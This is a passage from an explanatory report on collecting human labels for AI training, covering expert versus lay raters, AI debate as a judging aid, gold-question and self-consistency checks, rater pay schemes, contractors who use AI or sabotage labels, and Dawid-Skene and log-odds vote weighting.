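Experts can also be more useful for judging some qualities of a text than others. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports kappa scores for how much experts agreed with each other on three qualities of emotional-support messages: 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, respectively. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable because averaging removes some individual noise. Still, experts seem to add much more on soothing than on endorsing, where they agreed less with each other.

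Legal experts agree moderately well. When *AIReg-Bench* (2025) had legal experts judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.651. It was 0.615 for three legally trained annotators in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026). At least two of those three agreed on 96% of queries, but this is weak evidence of agreement because the figure would always be 100% with only two possible labels. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 but differed by almost two points on average. None of these studies tested whether lay people could do the same work. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers', but the experiment didn't establish which advice was better.

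In coding, the value of extra raters depends heavily on whether they can run the code. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 conversations and chose the better result. They agreed with the original crowd votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, an average of 83.2%, which is also how often they agreed with each other.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge short AI-written checks on a function's output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct checks but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If their errors were independent and the checks within each group were equally hard, a majority vote of five programmers would improve the overall score without catching more of the incorrect checks.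 It would recognise 88.6% of the correct checks and 48.1% of the incorrect ones.

### Who counts as an expert

The experts in these studies had different qualifications. *AIReg-Bench* included law students as well as qualified lawyers, *BigCodeArena* required years of practice, and Cecil and Freedman relied on a recruitment platform's certification. The listeners in the breakup-bot study were experienced volunteers, some with professional backgrounds in mental health.

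Many papers don't explain what they mean by "expert". Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with phrases such as "domain expert" in their titles. Fifty-one gave no explicit definition, and for 29 the reviewers couldn't infer an obvious one either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Díaz and Smith also point out that Snow and colleagues treated existing gold-standard labels as expert labels without specifying who had made them. Because the review selected papers by title, its counts may not be typical of the field.

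When papers did give a basis for expertise, it was usually education, certification or profession, and less often work experience. These help identify likely experts, but they don't show who will be accurate on a particular question. A hospital pharmacist, for example, may rarely see children's doses. Developers should define the expertise they need as narrowly as the question allows, then check candidates' scores on test questions.

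### Helping lay people judge

Developers can also try to help lay raters judge more accurately. In debate, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than continuing to defend it.

Early results on debate were mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates failed to help in 2022. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate beat advice from a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

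In most of these experiments, the single adviser had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. A more persuasive adviser can then make judges less accurate, as happened in a 2024 experiment that *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that assigning the answer makes the adviser artificially weak, since it may have to argue for an answer it wouldn't choose.

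The objection affects how to interpret the clearest result with lay people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. But judges with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it didn't. If judges reacted the same way to an adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70% of the time, it would help them more than debate did. Debate is therefore most useful when developers have little idea how often the adviser is right, or suspect it of misleading people.

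Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single assigned adviser left it at about 50%. Accuracy was highest with weighted voting among several judges, where it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real gains, but guessing would get 50%, so the assisted judges were still far from reliable. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debates hadn't covered, but that difference could easily be chance.

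A modest improvement in each judge's accuracy can produce a larger improvement in a majority vote. For five judges with independent errors, raising individual accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% would raise the majority's accuracy from about 74% to 84%. Judges who read the same debate aren't independent, though, because one clever false argument can mislead them all. Showing judges different debates on the same question might reduce this problem.

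Written AI explanations are a cheaper form of help, but the evidence for them is weaker. Kaufman and Murali gave some programmers a plain-language comment on each check. The comments brought no overall benefit. Poor comments made programmers less accurate than good comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) raises a related problem with AI fact-checking assistants. Developers may want human help most on the cases where the AI is least sure, but the AI's advice on those cases may be worse than the raters' own judgment. The search results and quotations it finds could still be useful, so developers can test showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict.

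### When to pay for experts

A small pilot is the best way to decide. Developers can choose about a hundred questions that a trusted reference can settle, including many about wrong outputs, and have both lay people and experts answer them without the reference. They should then compare the experts with the actual lay majority, because estimating the majority's accuracy from individual scores assumes that people make errors independently, and that assumption is the most likely to fail. They should also score correct and incorrect outputs separately, or they could miss a problem like the one with the Python programmers.

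Paying for the expert makes sense when

extra cost of the expert < extra accuracy × cost of a wrong label

In the trap example, the expert costs $3 more than seven lay raters and is right 5.9 percentage points more often. The expert is worth hiring if a wrong label costs more than about $51 ($3 divided by 0.059). An undetected wrong dose could easily cost more than that, while a wrong label for the tone of a greeting almost certainly wouldn't. If the pilot shows the lay majority doing as well as the expert for less money, the expert isn't worth hiring for that kind of question.

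Developers can also combine the two groups by sending an expert only the questions that divide the lay raters. Five independent lay raters who are each right 70% of the time would split three to two on about 44% of questions. Sending those questions to the expert would give 90.3% accuracy for $9.41 per question, which is more accurate and cheaper than using the expert alone. When some questions are traps, the same scheme reaches only 79.3%, because lay raters usually agree on the wrong answer to a trap and the expert never sees it.

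Experts should therefore also check a random sample of unanimous answers. If lay raters keep agreeing on wrong answers to one kind of question, experts should handle that kind from the start. An AI judge can flag more answers for experts to check. In Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts reviewed 592 passages that the AI had flagged and confirmed errors in 530. The AI judge can't replace the random sample, because the experts also found errors in 173 passages that it had passed.

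When there is no reference answer to check labels against, developers can have two or more experts judge the same sample before hiring one for the whole job. If the experts disagree with each other as often as they disagree with lay people, a single expert's label isn't worth paying extra for, and the money would be better spent on clarifying the question or supplying missing context.

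## Checking raters' work and paying for care

A pharmacist who could spot a wrong dose in ten minutes may well miss it in ten seconds. The developer receives the same click either way and can't see how hard the pharmacist looked. Economists call this moral hazard, where one side pays for effort and the other, who has to make the effort, can quietly do less. It affects experts and lay raters alike, so developers have to check some of the work even when they hire capable people, and they can tie pay to the results of those checks.

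### Gold questions, agreement and repeats

The three common checks test whether labels match a known standard (accuracy), whether other raters would give the same labels (reproducibility), and whether the same rater would give them again later (stability). *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) sets out this distinction, which comes from the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff.

Developers test raters' accuracy by mixing gold questions, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good gold question has a nearly certain answer and looks like the other questions. An unexpected answer doesn't show carelessness if people would split evenly on the question, and raters who can spot gold questions can take care only on those.

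To find gold questions for preference comparisons, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and keep those where it is most confident. For the most confident tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label over 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. They suggest that experts then filter the list. This is essential for factual questions, because a reward model that has learned to favour fluent answers could confidently choose an answer with the wrong dose, and a pharmacist who chose the correct one would be marked wrong.

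They also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Some got disguised gold questions, and others got the kind common in surveys, with an open instruction to pick a certain option. The researchers compared raters who passed every gold question with raters who failed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the other comparisons was wider with the disguised questions. But those questions may have measured skill as well as attention, since they required the same ability as the rest of the work.

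Comparing raters with each other tests whether their judgments are reproducible. It needs no answer key, and statistical methods can use patterns of agreement to estimate each rater's reliability. But it is a flawed test of care, because a careful pharmacist who disagrees with three hurried contractors gets the worst score.

Developers can test whether a rater's judgments are stable by asking the same question twice. This doesn't penalise unusual views, but it requires extra labels, and developers have to wait long enough for the rater to forget the first answer. They should also swap the order of the two outputs, or a rater who always clicks the left-hand one will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even a rater whose judgments are stable may not be judging what the developers wanted to measure, for example if they always take "helpful" to mean "informative".

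*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores raters by a weighted combination of their agreement with themselves and with others. With equal weights, a pharmacist who scores 0.95 for self-agreement and 0.55 for agreement with others gets 0.75 overall, the same as someone who scores 0.75 on both. It is better to keep the two scores separate, because the pharmacist may disagree with the others due to knowing more than they do.

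### How many checks are enough

A score on a few gold questions is only a rough estimate. If a rater is right with probability p on each of n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rater who is right 80% of the time, that gives

25 questions: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

100 questions: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A rater who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-90s, in percent, on 25 questions. If the developers drop everyone who scores below 70%, they will wrongly drop about 11% of such raters and keep about 15% of those who are right only 60% of the time. With 100 questions, these figures fall to under 1% and about 2.5%.

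Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can exploit a small set. That many questions are affordable for quick comparisons but not for expert work. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If each gold question takes ten minutes, 25 of them cost nearly $1,700 per lawyer, and each lawyer's score still has a standard error of 8 points.

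### Careful answers and coin flips

Gold questions work for facts such as drug doses, where someone can look up the answer. When raters choose between two decent answers, there may be no correct choice to look up. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse what developers can check instead.

In their model, a rater judges each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. A careful rater prefers output A with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers A. Careful raters can therefore disagree, and one label can't be used to prove that a rater was careless. The developers want to estimate η.

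The usual approach is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If the expert prefers A with probability q, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

½ + ηc/2, where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all pairs

If p and q are both 60%, then c = 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04, and a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time. A rater who flips coins agrees 50% of the time, so the expert's labels barely help to tell the two apart. If p and q are both 90%, c is 0.64 and the careful rater agrees 82% of the time.

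A better test of the same labels can't fully solve this. Any test can make two errors. It can pass a rater who isn't careful often enough, or fail one who is. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that the two error rates must add up to at least ½e^(−nD), where n is the number of labels checked and D measures how much the labels from the two kinds of rater differ. The bound holds even if the checker knows exactly how the population would split on every pair. When most pairs are close calls, D is near zero, so the total error can fall only very slowly as n grows.

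Their alternative is self-consistency: slip some comparisons into the queue twice and count how often the rater's two answers match. Coin flips match half the time. Careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for changes of mind. Overall, the chance of a match is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

The population's preferences don't appear in this formula, so a rater with unusual tastes can score as well as anyone. The table compares two raters under the model, one who is always careful and one who is careful 80% of the time. The assumption is that raters always get gold questions right when they are careful.

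| Check | Pass rate if always careful | Pass rate if careful 80% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Expert, pairs that split people 90–10 | 82% | 75.6% | 6.4 points |
| Expert, pairs that split people 60–40 | 52% | 51.6% | 0.4 points |
| Same question twice, δ = 0.02 | 99% | 89.2% | 9.8 points |
| Same question twice, δ = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | 3.6 points |

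The researchers applied the model to four real preference datasets through calculations and simulations, without paying or testing any raters. They used reward models or existing scores, some from GPT-4, to estimate how people would split on each pair. On three of the datasets, even an ideal expert check needed between 100 and 500 labels to bring the combined error down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo a few hundred of them, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. In the simulations, checking self-consistency beat the best an expert check could do in theory over a wide range of sample sizes. Its advantage was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with many close calls.

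These results depend on how often careful people change their minds. The researchers set δ at 0.02 in their contract simulations and tried values up to 0.20, but the real figure may be much higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If they were careful throughout, δ was 0.64.

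Results from ten people judging personalised answers can't settle the value of δ for other work, but a value anywhere near theirs would make the check less useful. At δ = 0.02, 50 repeats are enough to separate the two raters in the table fairly well. If the developers allow two mismatches, the always-careful rater fails about 1% of the time and the other passes about 8% of the time. At δ = 0.64, each rater would have to do nearly 1,400 repeats for the difference between them to reach even twice its standard error. Self-consistency would still work better than an expert check on close calls, but not on pairs where the population and the expert both typically split more lopsidedly than 80–20.

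The repeat experiment also gives reason to doubt the model, which uses the same δ for every pair, because people were less stable on close calls. The problem that weakens expert checks can therefore also affect self-consistency checks. A match rate also can't separate η from δ. The 68% could come from careful people with unsettled preferences, or from people with completely settled preferences who were careful only 36% of the time.

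A more basic weakness of using repeated questions is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer saves just as much effort and makes the same choice on every repeat. When pay depends on consistency, raters can easily earn it this way. Developers who use repeats therefore also need gold questions on which the longer answer is clearly worse.

### Bonuses and sliding pay

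Liu, Wang and colleagues then ask how a company should base pay on the checks. In their model, the rater dislikes risk and finds each extra bit of care harder than the last, while the company wants good data at a low price. If the company could see η directly, it would pay exactly enough to get the level of care that suits it best. The researchers measure real contracts against this ideal. In practice the company sees only n noisy checks, so pay depends partly on luck. Raters who dislike risk want extra pay to make up for that, which makes care more expensive.

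They compare two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to raters who pass enough checks, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Suppose the company repeats 100 comparisons a week, and a rater's repeated answers match 95% of the time. Under a binary contract that pays $50 for at least 95 matches, the rater would earn the bonus in about 62% of weeks, despite being equally careful every week. Under a linear contract that pays 50 cents per match, the rater would earn $47.50 a week on average, and usually within a dollar or two of that.

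As the number of checks, n, grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the binary contract and 1/n for the linear one. Going from 100 to 400 checks therefore cuts the binary shortfall to about 44% of what it was, and the linear shortfall to 25%. The researchers prove that no contract can improve on the 1/n rate. Binary contracts do worse because extra checks make a rater who is well above the pass mark almost certain of the bonus. The rater can then save effort by letting their performance slip towards the mark, until chance again affects whether they get the bonus.

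Economists had earlier found that binary contracts approach the ideal exponentially fast as the number of checks grows, but their model had workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort. A few checks are enough to tell a careful worker from a careless one, but it takes many to tell one who is 95% careful from one who is 94% careful.

Better checks also reduce the shortfall. By the researchers' formula, a linear contract would need about 45 times as many repeats at δ = 0.64 as at δ = 0.02 to come equally close to the ideal. But the shortfall may be small in money terms. In one of their simulated examples, a linear contract with 100 checks loses about 0.04% of the value the company could ideally get, and 45 times that is still under 2%. The example uses invented figures for the cost of effort and the value of data, so it shows only that the loss can be small.

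A bigger practical obstacle is how much the company has to pay per match. Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, each careful answer takes a minute, a coin flip takes no time, and an hour is worth $15. Going from 80% careful to fully careful takes the rater another 200 minutes, worth $50. With 100 repeats and δ = 0.02, the extra care produces only 9.8 more matches, so each match has to pay about $5.10. But a rater who flips coins would also match 50 times and collect $255. To avoid rewarding coin flips, the company would have to subtract $255 from everyone's pay, leaving coin-flippers with nothing and fully careful raters with about $250. The researchers' simulations allowed this negative base pay. Minimum-wage law prevents it for employees, so a real company may have to pay more in total or rely on dropping raters who fail.

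### Paying for honesty without an answer key

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers. Paying them simply for agreeing backfires, because they can agree more often by not reading what they rate. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are fine, and two raters who read them each judge correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. They will agree on 82% of the answers, compared with 100% if they both mark everything "fine" without reading.

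One solution is to subtract the rate at which their verdicts match on different questions. For the honest raters that rate is 62%, so they earn 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. Raters who mark everything "fine" also match 100% of the time on different questions, so they earn nothing. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes a related approach that pays raters for the mutual information between their labels, a measure of how well one rater's labels predict the other's. Under certain assumptions, honest answers earn the most.

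The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and for a guess at how many others will give each answer. It rewards accurate guesses and answers that are more common than raters predicted. If 30% of raters call a response unsafe when the average guess was 15%, "unsafe" scores ln(30/15) = 0.69 and "safe" scores ln(70/85) = −0.19. People tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so raters who see a danger expect it to be more widely seen than raters who don't. From a rater's point of view, the honest answer is therefore the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

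Raters who collude can defeat these schemes. Two raters could agree to fail every answer longer than 200 words. If half the answers are that long, the raters match 100% of the time on the same question and 50% on different ones, so they earn 0.50, more than twice the honest payment. With the truth serum, a group can agree to give a rare answer, which will then be more common than everyone else predicted. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that peer prediction always has an equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that no rater gains by abandoning on their own) in which the answers carry no information. With two raters and a single yes-or-no question, the simplest schemes always have such an equilibrium that pays better than honesty.

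The form of payment can also affect whether raters are honest. Most guarantees of honesty assume that every extra point is worth the same to a rater, which isn't true if the company pays a fixed bonus above a threshold. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for schemes that would keep raters honest under a wide range of payment rules, and found that no existing scheme naturally does so without strong assumptions.

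If a trusted evaluator can check a few answers, a simpler method may be better. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider checking each rater with some probability. Raters who are checked are paid for matching the evaluator, and the rest are paid unconditionally. They show that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes and needs fewer trusted evaluations. Suppose careful reading costs a rater 10 cents of time and raises the chance of a match from 50% to 90%. If the company checks 5% of answers, it has to pay at least $0.10 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $5 more for a match than for a mismatch to make careful reading worthwhile. This would work well for doses, with a pharmacist as the evaluator. On close preferences, such as pairs that split people 60–40, matching the evaluator would be weak evidence of a rater's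 care.

### Raters who use AI

Two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will tend to agree, even if they have had no contact with each other. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task. They based the estimate on keystroke data and a classifier for AI-written text, and warned that it might not carry over to tasks less suited to AI.

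Cheating like this may improve a rater's scores. Also in 2023, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. Its labels also agreed with each other more than those of crowd workers or trained annotators did. A rater who secretly used it could have passed all three checks more easily than an honest colleague. The developers would still lose what they were paying for, which is judgment from people who don't share the model's mistakes. They can get a model's labels themselves for a fraction of a cent each. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose and the rater asks the same chatbot whether the dose is right, the rater will probably miss the error.

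Companies do fire contractors for using AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported on contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. One told him that dismissals for AI use happen "all the time". Another, who admitted using AI, shared what looked like a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, said it bans language models on projects and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Cox's sources were anonymous and gave no total, so the article can't show how common such firings are.

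Cox also obtained the rules for people who review other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI detectors such as GPTZero, which the rules call unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and they may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Signs of AI use include repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Of these, only speed can help when a rater just clicks on the better of two answers. Keeping the evidence secret makes it hard for a contractor to challenge a false accusation.

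Labels that are too consistent may be a sign that a rater used a model. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert reader and three families of language models divide Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. When the reader repeated the task months later, the divisions were much the same but the labels differed. Shvets suggests that supposedly human labels as stable as the divisions look like a model's work. Because the study had only one human reader, this is a hypothesis worth testing and not yet a reason to accuse anyone. Bonuses for self-consistency would also reward the pattern that Shvets finds suspicious.

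Not every employer discourages AI use. Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's models for the contractor GlobalLogic, said that raters who didn't know something were to "just ask Gemini" and move on within five minutes instead of doing their own research. His account appears in a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity.

### Deliberate sabotage

Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output to sabotage the training. Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer the better of two answers. If 5% of the labels come from raters who choose at random, the better answer's share falls to 88%. If that 5% comes from saboteurs, who always choose against their own judgment, the share falls to 86%, so a saboteur lowers it about twice as much as a random rater does.

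The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. That is reasonable when several people label each pair, because the others can outvote a saboteur, but most pairs for InstructGPT got only one label.

Self-consistency checks can't catch a saboteur who reliably picks the worse answer, because those choices are consistent. Gold questions would expose the saboteur quickly, unless the saboteur recognises them and answers them honestly. Raters who exaggerate to pull a result towards their own view are harder to catch, since they may answer every factual question correctly.

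### Pay, deadlines and instructions

Some careless work is a predictable response to how companies set up the job. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Sixty-nine percent had to meet average task times, and more than half of those workers said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One worker described having five minutes to review a YouTube video that could be three hours long, with no pay for any extra time.

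A deadline like that penalizes careful work. At $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25. If checking a dose properly takes ten minutes and the company pays for five, the careful pharmacist earns half as much per hour as one who guesses. An accuracy bonus would have to exceed $1.25 per task to offset this.

Many workers also didn't know what counted as good work. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 46% said they got tasks they weren't trained for at least several times a week. One worker's employer demanded 97% accuracy under guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers the worker had to rate. A business specialist said a reviewer without business expertise had marked their work down. In cases like these, a low score may reflect problems with the answer key or the reviewer more than the quality of the rater's work.

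The report also says that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater could follow that rule carefully and still approve a clearly written answer that gives the wrong dose.

The survey drew its respondents from social media and worker networks, so it may over-represent unhappy workers, and it didn't measure label quality. One fact-checker's figure, that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, is only a guess. But better instructions can make a large difference, as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' hate-speech experiment. Before blaming raters who fail a check, developers can have a few of their own staff do the same tasks with the same instructions and time limit. If the staff fail too, a bonus or new raters probably won't help much.

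## Estimating reliability and turning it into weights

Developers can learn from checks that a pharmacist is right 90% of the time and a contractor 70%, but they still have to decide whose answer to use when the two disagree. If the question has a correct answer and the percentages are accurate, there is a best way to turn them into weights. Many datasets contain no gold questions, however, so developers first have to estimate reliability from the labels themselves.

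### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, which contain errors even when nobody knows the true answer. The problem is circular. The true answers would show who is reliable, and knowing who is reliable would help to find the true answers. The method starts with a guess and improves both together. The team that built *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of about 9,000 video clips labelled for states such as boredom and confusion, applied it in four steps:

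1. Guess the correct label for each item from the raters' answers.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters who scored well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or a set number of rounds is up.

Suppose three raters say whether the dose in each of six chatbot answers is correct, and the first guess is the majority vote.

| Chatbot answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority | After one round |
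|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (95%) |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes (83%) |
| 3 | no | no | yes | no | no (83%) |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes (83%) |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | no (83%) |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | yes | no (56%) |

A matches the majority on five of the six answers, and B and C each match it on four, so their estimated accuracies are 5/6, 2/3 and 2/3. On answer 6, A says no and the others say yes. If the dose is correct, the chance of those three votes is 1/6 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/54. If it is wrong, the chance is 5/6 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/54. Assuming that correct and wrong doses are equally common, the dose is wrong with probability 5/9, or 56%, so the verdict changes from yes to no.

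In the next round, each rater's score is the average probability that their answers are right. That gives 81% for A and 57% for B and C, and the probability that dose 6 is wrong rises to 71%. If the rounds continue, A settles at about 80% and B and C at 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Six items are far too few to conclude that B and C do no better than chance.

Rounding each guess to yes or no before scoring would be worse, because A would score 100% after one round and nobody could outvote A after that. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, point out that an estimate of exactly 0 or 1 can't change in later rounds, so they keep every estimate slightly inside those limits.

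The example uses a simplified version with one accuracy figure per rater. The full method estimates how often each rater gives each wrong label for each true label, which takes two figures per rater for yes-or-no questions and 20 for questions with five possible labels. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full version often overfits small datasets. With enough data, the extra detail can help. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 1,500 items with three labels each. With five expert and seven mediocre raters, Dawid-Skene was right on 88.7% of items and majority vote on 85.4%. When the pool included two hostile raters and errors depended on the true answer, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%.

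Gao and Zhou show that Dawid-Skene does much better than a majority vote when a few good raters are mixed in with many who guess, and that it does worse in other cases. With 100 perfect experts and 9,900 guessers, a majority vote gets about 16% of items wrong, and with many fewer experts it is little better than a coin flip. Dawid-Skene can find the experts because they agree with each other more than guessers do.

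The method does worse when raters are good at different things. Suppose half the raters know about dosing and half about clear wording. Each group is right 80% of the time on its own subject and guesses on the other, and only 100 of 10,000 questions are about wording. The method estimates each rater's reliability almost entirely from the dosing questions, so it gives the dosing group most of the weight on the wording questions too, where that group is guessing. A majority vote would weight both groups equally. Developers who can sort questions by subject beforehand can run the method separately on each subject, although 100 wording questions may be too few for good estimates.

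The method also can't distinguish a set of answers from its reverse, because the labels fit equally well if every answer is flipped and every rater who is right 80% of the time is treated as right 20% of the time. Gao and Zhou resolve this by assuming that the average rater is better than chance. That assumption is false on trap questions, which most lay raters get wrong in the same way, so the method lowers its reliability estimate for the pharmacist who correctly disagrees with them.

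### Raters who copy each other

Suppose rater C had copied B's answers in the table. B and C would then form the majority on every item and score 100%, while A would match them on three of the six items and score 50%. More rounds wouldn't help, because the guesses would already match B's and C's answers perfectly.

The same thing happens with any amount of data. If A is right 90% of the time and B, whom C copies, is right 60% of the time, B and C will appear perfect, while A will appear to be right only 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The final labels will be right 60% of the time, so the developers would do much better to use A alone.

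Raters who rely on the same chatbot or the same outdated table cause this problem unintentionally. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding raters may not fix it. In some cases, even though every rater is better than chance, a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong however many raters there are, because it treats a shared error as overwhelming evidence. When the raters are language models, Dawid-Skene can do worse than a majority vote, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%).

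Medical researchers use models like Dawid-Skene to assess diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that if the tests' errors were positively correlated, the model would overestimate their accuracy. But in the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independent errors was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. So for developers who distrust Dawid-Skene, one expert's labels aren't necessarily a safe substitute.

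A few gold questions can reveal copying. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should both be wrong on about 4% of yes-or-no questions. If they are both wrong on 15%, they probably share a source of error. Developers can then count them as one rater or leave one out.

### The best weight for a yes-or-no vote

Now suppose the developers know each rater's accuracy, p. If the true answer is yes, the rater says yes with probability p. If it is no, the rater says yes with probability 1 − p. A "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. If raters make errors independently and both answers are equally likely at the start, then

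odds of yes = (product of p/(1 − p) for those who say yes) / (product of p/(1 − p) for those who say no)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each rater adds a fixed amount to one side:

weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the rule of choosing the side with the larger total weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof that no other rule makes fewer errors, because for any set of votes, the side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

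| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

With log-odds weights, an expert who is right 90% of the time outvotes two lay raters who are each right 70% of the time, by 2.20 to 1.69. Three such lay raters outvote the expert, by 2.54 to 2.20. Both decisions are fairly close, since the expert is right in 62% of disagreements with two lay raters and 41% of disagreements with three. Weighting by accuracy itself would get the first case wrong, because the two lay raters would outvote the expert by 1.4 to 0.9.

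The weights can also show that some raters aren't worth paying. On a panel of this expert and two lay raters, the best rule always follows the expert and is right 90% of the time, so the lay raters add nothing. Giving all three an equal vote lowers accuracy to 86.8%. With a third lay rater, the best rule is right 91.0% of the time, slightly more often than the expert alone.

A rater who is right 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, so their "no" counts as a strong "yes". *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025), which restates the proof, makes the same point about reversing a consistently wrong rater's answers. Once the developers know that a rater is consistently sabotaging the task, that rater's answers are as informative as the expert's.

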